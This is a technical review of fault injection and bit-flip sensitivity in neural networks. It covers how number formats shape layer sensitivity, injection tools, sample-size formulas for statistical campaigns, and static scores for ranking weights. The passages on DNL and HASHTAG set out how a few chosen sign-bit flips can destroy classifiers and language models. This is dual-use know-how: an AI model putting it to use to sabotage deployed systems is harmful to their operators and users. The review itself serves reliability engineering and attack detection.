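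The number format can also create differences that look like properties of the layers. Huang and colleagues injected faults into ResNet18 with a single fixed-point format for the whole network, and again with a separate scale for each layer. Sensitivity varied widely between layers under the single format, but with separate scales the layers tolerated faults better and were much more alike. A single format has to be wide enough for the layer with the largest values, so the other layers get range they don't need, as the small digit classifier did in Q3.13.

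Ares uses one weight format for each network, so part of the spread that Reagen's team found may come from the format. Huang and colleagues measured the change in the network's output values rather than its accuracy, and they used a different network, so we can't use their results to estimate how much the format contributes to that spread. It is best to run the test in the format that the finished product will use, because a ranking made in Q3.13 could lead designers to protect the wrong layers of a model that stores weights as 8-bit integers with a scale for each layer.

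The way a format represents negative numbers also affects how much a bit flip changes a weight. In two's complement, flipping the sign bit of 0.25 in Q2.6 gives −1.75. In sign-magnitude encoding, which stores the sign separately from the size, the same flip gives −0.25. Because most weights are close to zero, a sign-bit flip usually changes them much less in sign-magnitude. Pyne and colleagues found that switching to sign-magnitude raised the tolerable bit error rate by up to ten times, close to what they got by protecting every sign bit perfectly. That gain is as large as the one Reagen's team got from removing spare bits, and it needs no extra memory.

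Layers can also be too coarse a unit. Huang and colleagues tested activations in the first three convolutional layers of VGG11 and found that, once each layer had its own scale, sensitivity varied more between channels within a layer than between layers. If the same holds elsewhere, protecting the most sensitive channels of several layers would do more good than protecting one whole layer. Even within a layer, the damage from flipping a given bit position depends on the value that the bit belongs to. *TreeFI* (2026) demonstrates this with 65,536 single flips at each of two bit positions in one layer of ResNet8, a small image classifier.

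### RAPID-DNN and the effect of depth

In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) used five image classifiers to test whether the most fragile layers are always in the same place, such as at the start of the network. If they were, finding them would take much less work. The researchers wanted to divide each network between two small accelerators and needed to know which layers to place most carefully.

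They faulted one layer at a time, choosing each weight or activation with a probability of 1% and flipping one of its 16 bits. They did this 50 times per layer and measured accuracy on the same 512 photographs each time. Four of the seven fault modes differ in which bit flips: one of the lowest four, one of the five just below the sign bit, the sign bit itself, or any bit at random. The other three are called burst, structured and targeted, but the paper doesn't define them, so another team would struggle to repeat that part. A layer's score is the average loss of accuracy across all seven modes, for weights and activations together.

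| Network | Most sensitive layers | Average loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | second convolution; first convolution | 57.85; 36.35 |
| SqueezeNet | first convolution; two layers of an early module | 31.53; 24.05 and 19.01 |
| ResNet18 | first convolution; two early layers | 39.25; 15.89 and 12.70 |
| VGG16 | last layer; second convolution | 18.25; 15.14 |
| MobileNetV2 | convolutions in the 2nd, 7th and 14th blocks | 20.37; 18.36; 17.63 |

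Early layers are prominent among the most fragile in four of the five networks, so they are a sensible place to start when time is short. Testing only early layers would have missed the most fragile layer of VGG16, which is its last, and two of the three most fragile in MobileNetV2. Debnath and colleagues conclude that depth alone doesn't predict sensitivity. Size doesn't predict it either, since the first fully connected layer of VGG16 ranked below the last despite having about 25 times as many weights and therefore receiving about 25 times as many weight faults.

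The most damaging bits also differed between networks. When the team faulted 10% of the values across whole networks, flips in the lowest four bits had almost no effect. Sign flips cut AlexNet's accuracy to 5.92%, while flips in the high bits below the sign cut it to 40.57%. SqueezeNet's accuracy fell to 35.53% after sign flips and to 18.14% after flips in the other high bits. Averaging over fault modes hides these differences, so someone who expects mainly one kind of fault should rank the layers by the damage that kind causes.

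These fault rates are extremely high. Flipping one bit in 1% of 16-bit values gives a bit error rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁴, more than 150,000 times the rate at which VGG16 began to lose accuracy in Ares. The results are also hard to reconcile with the Ares test. When Huang and colleagues repeated that test on VGG16, its error climbed steeply at a bit error rate of around 10⁻⁶, but in the RAPID-DNN experiments VGG16 still classified 66% of images correctly with 10% of its values faulted. A scale fitted to each layer would explain some of the difference, since it limits how far a flip can move a value, but the RAPID-DNN paper doesn't describe how it sets the scale. Its scores are best read as a ranking of layers within each network under heavy damage, and rare faults might produce a different ranking.

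Debnath and colleagues also tested whether their layer ranking was useful for dividing networks between two accelerators. With 10% of values faulted, average accuracy was 47.49% when they divided the networks for speed and energy alone, 55.03% when they also considered faults but treated all layers as equally sensitive, and 57.30% when they used the measured sensitivities. The ranking therefore contributed about a quarter of the average gain, but nothing in AlexNet. It is unclear why moving a layer between the accelerators should help at all, because the team simulated the same faults at the same rate on both. This doubt doesn't affect the layer scores, which don't depend on how the networks were divided.

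*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) reports that layers within individual generative models also differ widely in their sensitivity to a little random noise, added to one layer at a time. Noise changes many values slightly, whereas a bit flip can change one value enormously, so the two tests may rank layers differently. The paper also tested bit flips in 1% of the stored numbers in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It scored the resulting pictures in decibels, where a higher score means a closer match to the originals. Flips in the lowest mantissa bits gave a score of about 27 dB, while flips in the sign or exponent gave a score below 10 dB.

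### Tools for running the tests

Most current tools for image networks work with PyTorch. *PyTorchFI*, by Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, uses PyTorch's hooks, which are pieces of code that run whenever a chosen layer produces its output and can change activations without modifying the network's own code. The tool edits weights before the run, as Ares does. Injecting a fault changed the running time by less than a hundredth of a second per image, which let the team make more than 107 million injections in six classifiers with 8-bit activations. Slightly under 1% of single-bit flips changed the network's classification.

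PyTorchFI injects a set number of faults, so repeating the Ares procedure requires a tool that accepts a bit error rate, such as MRFI or the newer PyTorch version of Ares that Pyne and colleagues released. MRFI reads its instructions from a separate file and can target bits, single activations, channels or layers. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes an extension of PyTorchFI for large test campaigns. The extension detects infinite and invalid values and counts detected errors separately from silent ones. For networks written in TensorFlow, *TensorFI* (2020) offers faults ranging from flipping one bit to replacing an operation's entire output with zeros.

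All these tools are fast because they change numbers in the network instead of simulating the chip. Mahmoud and colleagues put the speedup over low-level simulation at between 10,000 and a million times. However, a fault in a processor's registers has no direct equivalent in these tools, so the tester has to decide which weights or activations it would corrupt. Huang and colleagues compared MRFI with a simulator that models an accelerator's internal structure, using VGG16 with 32-bit floats. In both, the high exponent bits caused most of the errors, and accuracy fell in a similar way as the number of bit flips grew. The remaining differences came mainly from how the accelerator moves data and schedules its work, which MRFI doesn't model.

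## Deciding how many faults to inject

Even with fast tools, trying every possible fault takes too long for all but the smallest networks. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each. Each bit can stick at 0 or 1, so there are 17,174,144 possible stuck-at faults. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues injected them all, one at a time, and ran 10,000 images after each, which took about 37 days (*Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, 2023). Most testers instead inject a random sample of faults and use it to estimate the effect of the rest, a method called statistical fault injection.

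### The sample-size formula

Suppose a tester wants to know what share of all possible faults would make the network fail, for example by giving a wrong answer. The number of faults to inject is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p))),

where

- n is the number of faults to inject;
- N is the number of possible faults;
- e is the margin of error, so 0.01 means one percentage point either way;
- t depends on the confidence level, and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%;
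- p is the share of faults that the tester expects to cause a failure.

*Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle et al., 2009) proposed this calculation for testing circuits. Testers don't know p before the test, so they usually set it to 0.5, which maximizes p(1 − p) and therefore the sample size.

For a 1% margin of error and 99% confidence, t²p(1 − p)/e² is 2.58² × 0.25 / 0.01², or 16,641. For ResNet-20, with 17 million possible faults, n is 16,625. For MobileNetV2, with 141 million possible stuck-at faults, it is 16,639. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, and so 16 billion possible bit flips, it is 16,641. The size of the model hardly affects the number of injections needed, just as an opinion poll needs about as many people in a large country as in a small one. At the speed of the 37-day campaign, 16,625 injections would take under an hour.

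Setting p to 0.5 wastes injections when failures are rare. In ResNet-20, the true share of faults that caused failures was 1.16%. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2025) start with a small sample and use the failures they observe to decide how many more faults to inject. In one run they injected 670 faults, of which 1.32% caused failures, and then another 206. After all 876 injections, the estimate was 1.28%, with a margin of error of 0.98 percentage points. Ten such runs averaged 980 injections each.

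A one-point margin isn't much use here, though, because with an estimate of 1.28%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.26%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points took about 70,000 injections, and 0.01 points took 5.3 million.

### Why an average doesn't find hotspots

Almost none of ResNet-20's bit positions have a failure rate close to the 1.16% average. Ruospo and colleagues found no failures from faults in the lowest 20 bits of its 32-bit weights, and few or none from the other bits except the top exponent bit. Since that bit produces nearly all the failures but accounts for only 1/32 of the possible faults, about 37% of the faults there must be harmful.

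A disastrous bit can be far rarer than this. If one bit in 10 million is disastrous, the chance that n random injections all miss such bits is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n / 10,000,000).

To bring the chance of missing every disastrous bit down to 5%, n has to be 10,000,000 × ln 20, or about 30 million. That many injections give a 95% chance of hitting at least one disastrous bit, but they may miss others. A sample of 16,641 has only a 0.17% chance of hitting one. If the network is small and the tester never repeats a bit, fewer injections are needed, but still too many to be practical. With exactly 10 million bits, one of them disastrous, a 95% chance of hitting it takes 9.5 million injections.

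A campaign with no failures can still miss many harmful faults. After n injections without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true share of faults that cause failures is below about 3/n. For 16,641 injections, that limit is 1.8 in 10,000, so nearly 17,000 of the 93 million bits in ResNet-18's weights could still be harmful. Ruospo and colleagues state that their method isn't intended to find every critical fault.

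A single sample of the whole network also cannot reliably rank its layers, because small layers receive too few injections. Of the 16,625 injections in ResNet-20, only 27 fall in the first layer, which contains few of the weights. If 1.16% of the faults in that layer are harmful, 27 injections have about a 73% chance of producing no failures, which would make the layer appear safe. In MobileNetV2, the smallest layer would get about two injections.

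### Separate samples for each layer and bit position

The formula assumes that every fault has the same chance of causing a failure. This is false for a whole network but closer to true for one bit position in one layer. Ruospo and colleagues therefore divide the faults into groups and apply the formula to each group. This method is called stratified sampling. Engineers were already using it for fault injection by 1999, when *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat) examined how to estimate the results.

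Dividing the network this finely takes many more injections, since each group needs its own sample. To reduce the number, Ruospo's team replaces p = 0.5 with an estimate for each bit position. They calculate how far a flip at that position moves the weights on average, counting flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 in proportion to how often each bit value occurs. They rescale these averages to run from 0 to 0.5. A position with an estimated p of 0.001 needs about 67 injections in a large layer, compared with 16,641 at p = 0.5.

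They compared four ways of sampling with the full campaigns on ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2, aiming each time for a 1% margin with 99% confidence.

| What the formula is applied to | Injections, ResNet-20 | Average margin per layer, ResNet-20 (percentage points) | Injections, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 | 16,639 |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 0.19 | 838,988 |
| Each bit position in each layer, p = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 0.06 | 14,894,400 |
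| Each bit position in each layer, p estimated | 207,837 | 0.08 | 778,951 |
| Every fault injected | 17,174,144 | none | 141,029,376 |

When they estimated p, they injected 1.21% of ResNet-20's faults and 0.55% of MobileNetV2's, and their estimates stayed within one point of the full results. For MobileNetV2 they report average margins of 0.01 points or less, which are hard to reconcile with the formula. When they sampled each layer as a whole, they injected about 15,500 faults per layer, and with a failure share near 1% the margin should be around 0.2 points. The margin for ResNet-20 under the same sampling is 0.19 points, close to what the formula predicts. For ResNet-20, estimating p gave a smaller margin with fewer injections because most injections went to the top exponent bit, where nearly all the failures occur.

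*A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) makes a similar comparison on U-Net, a network that divides images into regions. A simple random campaign and a badly designed statistical one both missed some of U-Net's critical features. A properly designed campaign injected 0.07% of the possible faults and measured every layer and bit position to within one point.

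Estimating p from the size of the change gives ResNet-20's first layer 2,732 injections, equivalent to full samples for only about three of the 32 bit positions. This is sensible for 32-bit floats, but in 8-bit integers, where no bit position dominates so strongly, the same method could leave harmful positions almost untested. Ruospo's team tested only 32-bit floats.

### Importance sampling

Transient faults in a processor are also difficult to sample because they affect some places far more often than others. In YOLOv3, an object detector, Tyagi and colleagues calculated that a weight in the first convolutional layer is about 60 times as likely to suffer a fault as one in the twelfth. A tester who picks places uniformly has to multiply each result by the probability of a fault there to estimate the expected accuracy after a fault, and a few results can then account for most of the estimate.

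Suppose a fault can occur in 1,000 places. One of them receives half of all faults, the other 999 share the rest equally, and accuracy after any fault is 80%. A campaign that draws 100 places uniformly and weights each result by the probability of a fault there will probably miss that one place and estimate the accuracy at about 40%. If it hits that place once, the estimate rises to about 440%. Tyagi and colleagues got accuracy estimates above 100% from uniform sampling for all three of their larger networks.

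Importance sampling means drawing some places more often than others and then correcting for it:

estimate = average of (p × A / q),

where p is the probability that a fault hits the place, A is the accuracy afterwards, and q is the probability with which the tester draws that place. If q equals p, the two cancel and the estimate is simply the average accuracy over the draws. In the example above, it would be 80% from the first draw.

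Tyagi and colleagues tried this rule and a refinement that also uses a rough guess at A. They guessed that a flip in the top exponent bit lowers accuracy by 15%, a flip in any of the next four exponent bits lowers it by 8%, and other flips have no effect. A poor guess slows the campaign but doesn't bias the result, because dividing by q corrects for it.

The experiments covered five networks: two small digit classifiers, AlexNet, MobileNet and YOLOv3. A campaign counted as converged once the average over 300 samples was within 0.3% of the reference value and varied little. Both versions of importance sampling converged on all five networks before the end of the charts, which stop at between about 2,000 and 10,000 samples. Uniform sampling converged on none of them. The reference values for the digit classifiers came from testing every fault site, 352,000 in one and 412,000 in the other, so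 importance sampling reduced the number of tests at least fifty-fold.

Testing every site in MobileNet would have taken 111 years at one second per site. For the three larger networks, the team instead picked 500,000 sites at random and treated them as the whole population. The comparison shows that importance sampling recovers the average over those sites, but the random selection would probably have missed a very rare disastrous site.

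Importance sampling of this kind is also a poor way to look for hotspots. It draws sites in proportion to p × A, so with the refined rule a site that leaves the network with lower accuracy is drawn slightly less often. This is efficient for estimating average accuracy, because a site where accuracy falls to zero adds nothing to the sum. Drawing in proportion to p times the expected *loss* of accuracy would be better for finding damage. *ISimDL* (2023) describes a sampling method for this purpose that tries harmful faults early and can go on to cover the rest. In its comparison, about 80% of the faults that an existing targeted method selected were harmful, but that method covered only about 20% of the possible faults. Random sampling could reach every possible fault, but most of the faults it drew had no effect.

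### Sampling by value

The damage from a bit flip depends on the value it changes, as well as on the layer and bit position. *TreeFI* therefore divides each group of values that share a layer and bit position into ranges of values that a flip changes by similar amounts. It sets the ranges with a regression tree, a simple statistical model that splits data where an outcome changes most. The tree uses only how far the flip moves the number, so this step needs no fault injection, and it produces at most about 15 ranges per group.

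Each range gets a risk score r between 0 and 1, which is higher when a flip causes a larger change. The number of injections in the range is proportional to

W × √(r(1 − r)),

where W is the share of values that fall in it. Common ranges get more injections, and so do ranges where the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose one range holds 90% of the values and has a risk of 0.01, while another holds 10% and has a risk of 0.5. The first gets about 64% of the injections and the second about 36%.

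The tester then has to weight the results by W. If no injections in the first range cause failures and 40% of those in the second do, the failure share is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. Counting failures across all the injections would give 14%, because the tester oversampled the second range.

The strongest test covered activations in ResNet8, where a full campaign of 9,437,184 injections was feasible. The new method took 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. The earlier method from Ruospo's team, with p estimated for each bit position, took 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. Both were within one point of the full results on average, but the new method was more accurate around the most fragile layers and bits, and it identified the same ones as the full campaign.

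The iterative method needed 979,021 injections, more than the method it was meant to improve on. It starts by sampling every group, including the many bit positions that turn out to be harmless. Iteration needed far fewer injections in ResNet-20 with one group per layer, but it can lose that advantage when there are hundreds of small groups.

The savings were larger for activations in DeiT, a family of image classifiers built on the transformer design that language models also use. For DeiT-Small, the calculated number of injections fell from 1,749,489 to 24,254. The savings for weights were smaller, because weights vary less in size:

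| Weights tested | Injections, p estimated per bit position | Injections, sampling by value |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, all layers | 753,050 | 79,426 |
| RepVGG-A0, 10 layers | 1,108,540 | 62,063 |
| DeiT-Tiny, 6 layers | 310,446 | 48,465 |

The failure shares for weights differed from those of the two older methods by less than 0.05 points on average. But *TreeFI* includes no full campaign on weights, so this agreement doesn't show that any of the sampling methods is right. The method can also concentrate its injections too much. In ResNet8, 28 of 88 combinations of settings produced an error above one point for at least one layer and bit position. These included nearly all the settings that made the risk score rise very steeply, and none of those that made it rise gently.

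### Signs that a campaign is too small

The easiest way to check whether a campaign injected enough faults is to repeat it with a new random seed, which selects different faults. Suppose 1% of the faults in one layer are harmful and 2% in another, and the tester injects 100 faults into each. On average, the first layer will have one failure and the second will have two. But in about 18% of campaigns the first layer will have more failures than the second, and in another 21% they will tie. If two seeds rank different layers as the most vulnerable, the difference between those layers is smaller than the noise.

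Confidence intervals reveal the same problem without a second campaign. After n injections, the measured margin is

margin = t × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)),

where p̂ is the share of injections that caused failures. For the two layers above, the 99% intervals stop overlapping at about 3,800 injections per layer. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two layers are equal, however. Calculating an interval for the difference between them is a less strict test and would separate these two at about 2,000 injections each. Either way, a network with 20 layers has 190 pairs to compare. Even if all the layers were equally fragile, about two pairs would appear to differ at 99% confidence.

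This formula doesn't work when no injection causes a failure, because the measured share and the margin are then both zero. A zero margin would suggest perfect certainty, even after a single harmless injection. The tester should use the 3/n limit instead, or 4.6/n for 99% confidence.

When the score is the average loss of accuracy, a few runs can determine the result, as in the LeNetCNN test, where the mean error was nearly twice the median. Suppose 99 runs each lose 0.1 points of accuracy and one loses 60. The mean loss is 0.7 points, but without the worst run it is 0.1. The 99% margin of error on that 0.7-point mean is about 1.5 points, more than twice the mean. A layer's rank then depends on whether its runs include one rare fault.

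Injecting more faults can't make up for testing too few inputs. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) injected 500 faults per layer for each input, nearly 42 million in all, using randomly selected photographs. Their results still depend on how well those photographs represent the images the network will process in use. A second seed should therefore select new test inputs as well as new faults.

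### When to stop

A tester who needs a ranking in order to protect some of the layers can stop once the choice of layers is settled, even if the order of the others is still uncertain. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Before starting, define a failure, decide how many layers to protect, and choose the smallest difference in failure share that would matter.
2. Inject about 670 faults into each layer, enough for a margin of five points at worst. If the ranking is by bit position as well, sample each position separately.
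3. Calculate each layer's failure share and 99% interval, using 4.6/n as the upper limit where there were no failures.
4. Add injections only to the layers near the cut-off, in a few large batches. Stopping the moment a margin looks small enough favours lucky results.
5. Stop when the intervals on either side of the cut-off no longer overlap, or when they are so narrow that any remaining difference is too small to matter. In the second case, report the layers as tied.
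6. Repeat the campaign with a new seed. If it selects different layers and they aren't tied, combine the two samples and return to step 4.

Suppose a tester can protect only three layers, and the layers ranked third and fourth have failure shares of 2.0% and 1.5%, each with a margin of 0.4 points, so their intervals overlap. Four times as many injections would halve the margins, giving intervals of 1.8% to 2.2% and 1.3% to 1.7%, which would settle the choice. If the score is average loss of accuracy, the tester should also check that removing the worst run from any layer doesn't change the choice.

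These steps rank layers by their average response to random faults. The campaign gives only an upper limit on how common bits that are disastrous on their own are. If even one such bit in 10 million would be unacceptable, the tester needs a method that searches for harmful bits directly.

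## Scoring parameters without injecting faults

A static score gives every weight or bit a number, so finding a harmful bit doesn't depend on random sampling. The score only estimates the damage a fault would cause, and its accuracy depends on the information used to compute it. The scores that take the least compute use only the stored weights. Others also use gradients, which require running the fault-free network on some inputs.

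### Scores from the weights alone

The simplest static score is a weight's absolute value. A large weight multiplies its input by a large number, so corrupting it should change the output more. Liu and colleagues write that a network's outputs are usually more sensitive to large weights. But *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) compared ways of choosing which weights to fault in two image classifiers and found that faults in the largest weights did only moderate damage. Its explanation is that size alone doesn't show how important a weight is to the network as a whole.

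*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* adds two rules to this score. Its method, Deep Neural Lesion (DNL), looks for the weights whose sign bits would do the most harm if they flipped together:

1. Take the weights in the first ten layers.
2. Sort them by absolute value, largest first.
3. Go down the list, taking at most one weight from each filter if the network is convolutional.
4. Stop after k weights, where k is the number of flips to plan for.

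The restriction to early layers matters most when the largest weights are in later layers, as in the image classifier ShuffleNetV2. Reversing ShuffleNetV2's largest weight removed 0.13% of its accuracy, while reversing the largest weight in its first ten layers removed 93.9%. This is probably because every later layer processes an error that starts early, although the paper offers this explanation only as motivation and relies on its experiments. However, DNL would never examine the most fragile layer of VGG16, which Debnath's team found was its last, the sixteenth.

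The limit of one weight per filter prevents sign flips from cancelling each other. Suppose a filter detects edges by giving two neighbouring pixels weights of 2 and −2, and the pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.8. The filter's output is 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2. Flipping the sign of the first weight changes the output to −3.4, but flipping both signs changes it only to −0.2. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so flips in the same filter often cancel in this way. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy. Adding a third flip in the same filter as an earlier one reduced the accuracy loss to 47%, while adding it in a different filter increased the loss to 94%.

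The team tested DNL on 48 classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Two sign flips chosen by DNL removed 99.8% of MobileNetV2's accuracy, but ten removed only 32% of ResNet152's. Random sign flips did far less damage, and for many of the classifiers even 100,000 had no consistent effect. DNL also worked on object detectors, where a single flip reduced the detection score of one version of Mask R-CNN from 0.38 to 0.01.

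Some of the paper's figures conflict. ResNet50's loss of accuracy after eight DNL flips is 99.7% in one table and 40.8% in another. The paper also reports that 43 of the 48 classifiers lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten flips, but its detailed DNL results include at least six that lost less. These conflicts make the results for individual models less reliable, but they don't undermine the main finding that a few large early weights can be critical.

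The team also tested DNL on several language models, using 50 mathematics questions. They dropped the filter rule and chose weights either from the first five blocks (groups of layers that repeat through the model) or from all layers. The more damaging range differed between models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two flips in the first five blocks reduced accuracy from 78% to zero, while it took seven flips chosen from all layers to do the same. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, 30 flips in the first five blocks removed only 2.3% of the accuracy, but 14 flips chosen from all layers removed all of it. Anyone using DNL on a language model should therefore try both ranges.

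DNL also depends on the number format. A sign flip changes a large floating-point weight more than a small one, but it moves every 8-bit integer weight by the same 128 steps, so the weight's absolute value doesn't indicate how far a flip moves it. For example, 64 becomes −64, while 127, the largest value, becomes −1. When Wang and colleagues tested DNL's choices in three language models, flipping one 8-bit sign bit at a time, 191 of the 192 flips reduced accuracy by less than a tenth. The losses may be small partly because DNL chooses weights to flip together.

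*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reports the same losses for several 8-bit classifiers as for their full-precision versions. That would make sense if the test reversed each weight's sign, as the published algorithm does, but it would be surprising if the test flipped the stored bit.

### Adding the gradient and the curvature

A better estimate multiplies the change in a weight by its gradient and adds a correction for curvature. For a weight that changes by d,

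change in loss ≈ g × d + ½ × h × d²,

where g is the gradient and h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the weight changes. This is the start of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near one point by a straight line and then by a parabola. A first-order score uses only g × d, and a second-order score uses both terms.

The idea dates from 1990, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used it to make networks smaller by deleting unimportant weights, a process called pruning. Deleting a weight w means changing it by −w. They assumed that training had already minimised the loss, so that g was zero, that the weights didn't affect one another, and that the loss followed a parabola. This leaves

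damage from deleting w ≈ ½ × h × w².

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of this score increased the error far less than deleting the smallest weights first. The predicted error matched the measured error for about the first 800 deletions, then the two diverged. They attributed this to interactions among the many deletions and to the parabola's poor fit when larger weights are deleted. The prediction therefore worked for the weights that mattered least, but it is weakest for those that matter most, which a fault ranking needs to identify.

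The same formula provides a justification for DNL. Reversing a weight's sign changes it by −2w, so if g is zero the estimated damage is 2 × h × w². If all the weights in a layer have about the same curvature, reversing those with the largest magnitude does the most damage. But reversing a smaller weight can do more damage if its curvature is high enough. For example, a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 scores 0.5.

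A variant called 1P-DNL, or 1-DNL, estimates the missing information from one random input, such as an image of pure noise. It has no correct answer to compare with the network's output, so it adds up all the outputs and calculates the gradient of that total. Its score is

|w| + |w × g + ½ × w² × g²|,

with g² as a rough substitute for the curvature. Training doesn't minimise the total of the outputs on a noise image, so this gradient need not be close to zero. Like many pruning scores, the formula doesn't use the exact change that a sign flip causes. Its second part estimates the effect of adding w to the weight, which doubles it.

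In ResNet50, 1P-DNL's top-ranked flip alone removed 99.4% of the accuracy, compared with 6.6% for DNL's. The team repeated the test with ten random inputs on each of five classifiers, and the choice of input made little difference. Using a gradient didn't always help. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with choices limited to the first five blocks, 1P-DNL needed four flips to reduce accuracy to zero and DNL needed two. The team also compared scoring formulas across the 48 classifiers and found that some were more vulnerable to flips chosen by curvature and others to flips chosen by size, so 1P-DNL's score includes both.

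These scores rank whole weights. To rank individual bits, a tester can put the exact change in the weight from each bit flip into the Taylor formula. For example, an 8-bit integer weight of 3 with a scale of 0.01 has a value of 0.03. Its gradient might be 0.5 and its curvature 2.

| | Sign bit | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| Integer after the flip | −125 | 67 |
| Change in the weight | −1.28 | +0.64 |
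| First-order score | −0.64 | +0.32 |
| Curvature term | +1.64 | +0.41 |
| Second-order score | +1.00 | +0.73 |

Under the first-order score, flipping the sign bit improves the network and flipping the next bit harms it. With the curvature term included, both flips do harm, and flipping the sign bit does more. The order reverses because the curvature term is proportional to the square of the change in the weight. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight twice as much as flipping the next bit, so its curvature term is four times as large.

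### Where the estimates fail

In the example, flipping the sign bit changes the weight by more than 40 times its original value. The formula describes the loss close to the current weight, and the true curve could have almost any shape that far away. The second-order score is probably the better guide here, but confirming that would require running the damaged network.

Flipping an exponent bit can change a floating-point weight too much for the formula to be accurate. When a flip of the top exponent bit turns an FP16 weight of 0.5 into 32,768 and the curvature is 2, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by about a billion. A classifier that guesses evenly among 1,000 categories has a cross-entropy loss (the average of −ln p for the correct answers) of only about 7. The score correctly marks the bit as dangerous but can't reliably rank such bits against each other.

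Good training causes a different problem, because it pushes the gradients towards zero. If the gradient in the example were 0.001, the first-order scores would be −0.00128 for the sign bit and +0.00064 for the next bit. If it were −0.001, both signs would change and the order would reverse. Different test images could easily cause such a small shift. The curvature terms would still be 1.64 and 0.41, so they would determine nearly all of the second-order score. A first-order ranking of a well-trained network may therefore be largely noise.

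Scores for single flips also can't be added up to predict the damage from several. When two weights change by d₁ and d₂, the second-order formula gains a term

h₁₂ × d₁ × d₂,

where h₁₂ measures how strongly a change in one weight affects the gradient of the other. Suppose two weights are both like the one in the example and both sign bits flip. Each flip alone scores 1.00. If h₁₂ is 1, the pair scores about 3.64, and if h₁₂ is −1, the pair scores only 0.36, less than either flip alone.

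Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strong interactions of this kind in every problem they examined. They trained a network with nine weights to recognise when exactly one of two inputs is on, then used three methods to choose a weight to delete. Over several training runs, their method, which includes the interactions, always chose a weight the network could do without. The other two methods, choosing by size and by the 1990 score, sometimes removed a weight the network needed, and retraining couldn't repair the damage. But the full table of interactions has an entry for every pair of weights. For ResNet-18, with nearly 12 million weights, that is about 140 trillion entries.

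Gradients and curvatures also depend on the examples used to calculate them. If a filter responds only to bicycles and the examples include none, faults in its weights will appear harmless. When a unit's sum is negative for every example, ReLU turns it into zero and a tiny change to one of the unit's weights has no effect, so the gradient and curvature for that weight are exactly zero. A bit flip that makes the sum strongly positive could still do serious damage, but no Taylor score calculated from those examples would reveal it.

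### HASHTAG's score for layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, turned the first-order score into a ranking of layers. Their aim was to detect attacks by regularly checking whether any weights had changed, and checking only the most vulnerable layers saves time. They assumed that a flip reverses a weight, so the estimated change in loss is −2 × g × w. Squaring this and dropping the constant gives

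sensitivity = (g × w)².

A layer's score is the average of its five highest sensitivities. They chose five after testing the search that Rakin's team had developed. They ran it 50 times on each of several versions of two classifiers, and on average it flipped no more than about five bits in any one layer. They calculated the gradients from 20 training images per category.

Averaging only the five highest sensitivities in a layer prevents the many insensitive weights in a large layer from masking a few critical ones. If five weights in a layer of a million have a sensitivity of 1 and the rest have zero, the average over the whole layer is 0.000005, while the average of the top five is 1. The top-five average is appropriate for an attacker who can choose those five weights, but it exaggerates the danger from random faults, because a random flip would hit one of them only once in 200,000 times.

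The assumption that a flip reverses the weight causes the same difficulty with 8-bit integers as it does for DNL. Compare two weights with a scale of 0.01:

| | Weight of 0.03, gradient −0.5 | Weight of 0.64, gradient −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| HASHTAG's sensitivity | 0.000225 | 0.001024 |
| Actual change when the sign bit flips | −1.28 | −1.28 |
| First-order estimate for that change | +0.64 | +0.064 |

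HASHTAG scores the larger weight more than four times as high, although the first-order estimate for the real flip is ten times higher for the smaller one. Using the actual change would correct this without extra passes. Squaring also discards the direction of the effect, so a flip that should lower the loss scores the same as one that should raise it by the same amount.

Even so, the score predicted which layers the search would attack. In ResNet20, the two highest-scoring layers were also the two that the search hit most often. MobileNetV2 was a harder test because the search needed only about three flips to ruin it and could place them in any of 53 layers. Monitoring the five highest-scoring layers caught every attack, whereas monitoring five random layers would catch an attack on three layers only about a quarter of the time. In VGG11, monitoring one layer was enough, but this result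 is less impressive because the search made about 90 flips across 11 layers.

Some of this agreement arises because the search also uses gradients to choose its candidates. Javaheripi and Koushanfar didn't consider random faults, so their results don't show whether the ranking would be useful to a reliability engineer.

### DeepVigor's ranges

The Taylor scores estimate how much damage a given change would do. *DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates how much a neuron's output can change before the network gives a different answer.

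Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and an error e in one neuron's output adds 0.5e to the cat score and subtracts 0.25e from the dog score. The answer changes to "dog" when

1 − 0.25e > 4 + 0.5e,

which means when e is below −4. The neuron can absorb any increase, and any decrease of up to 4.

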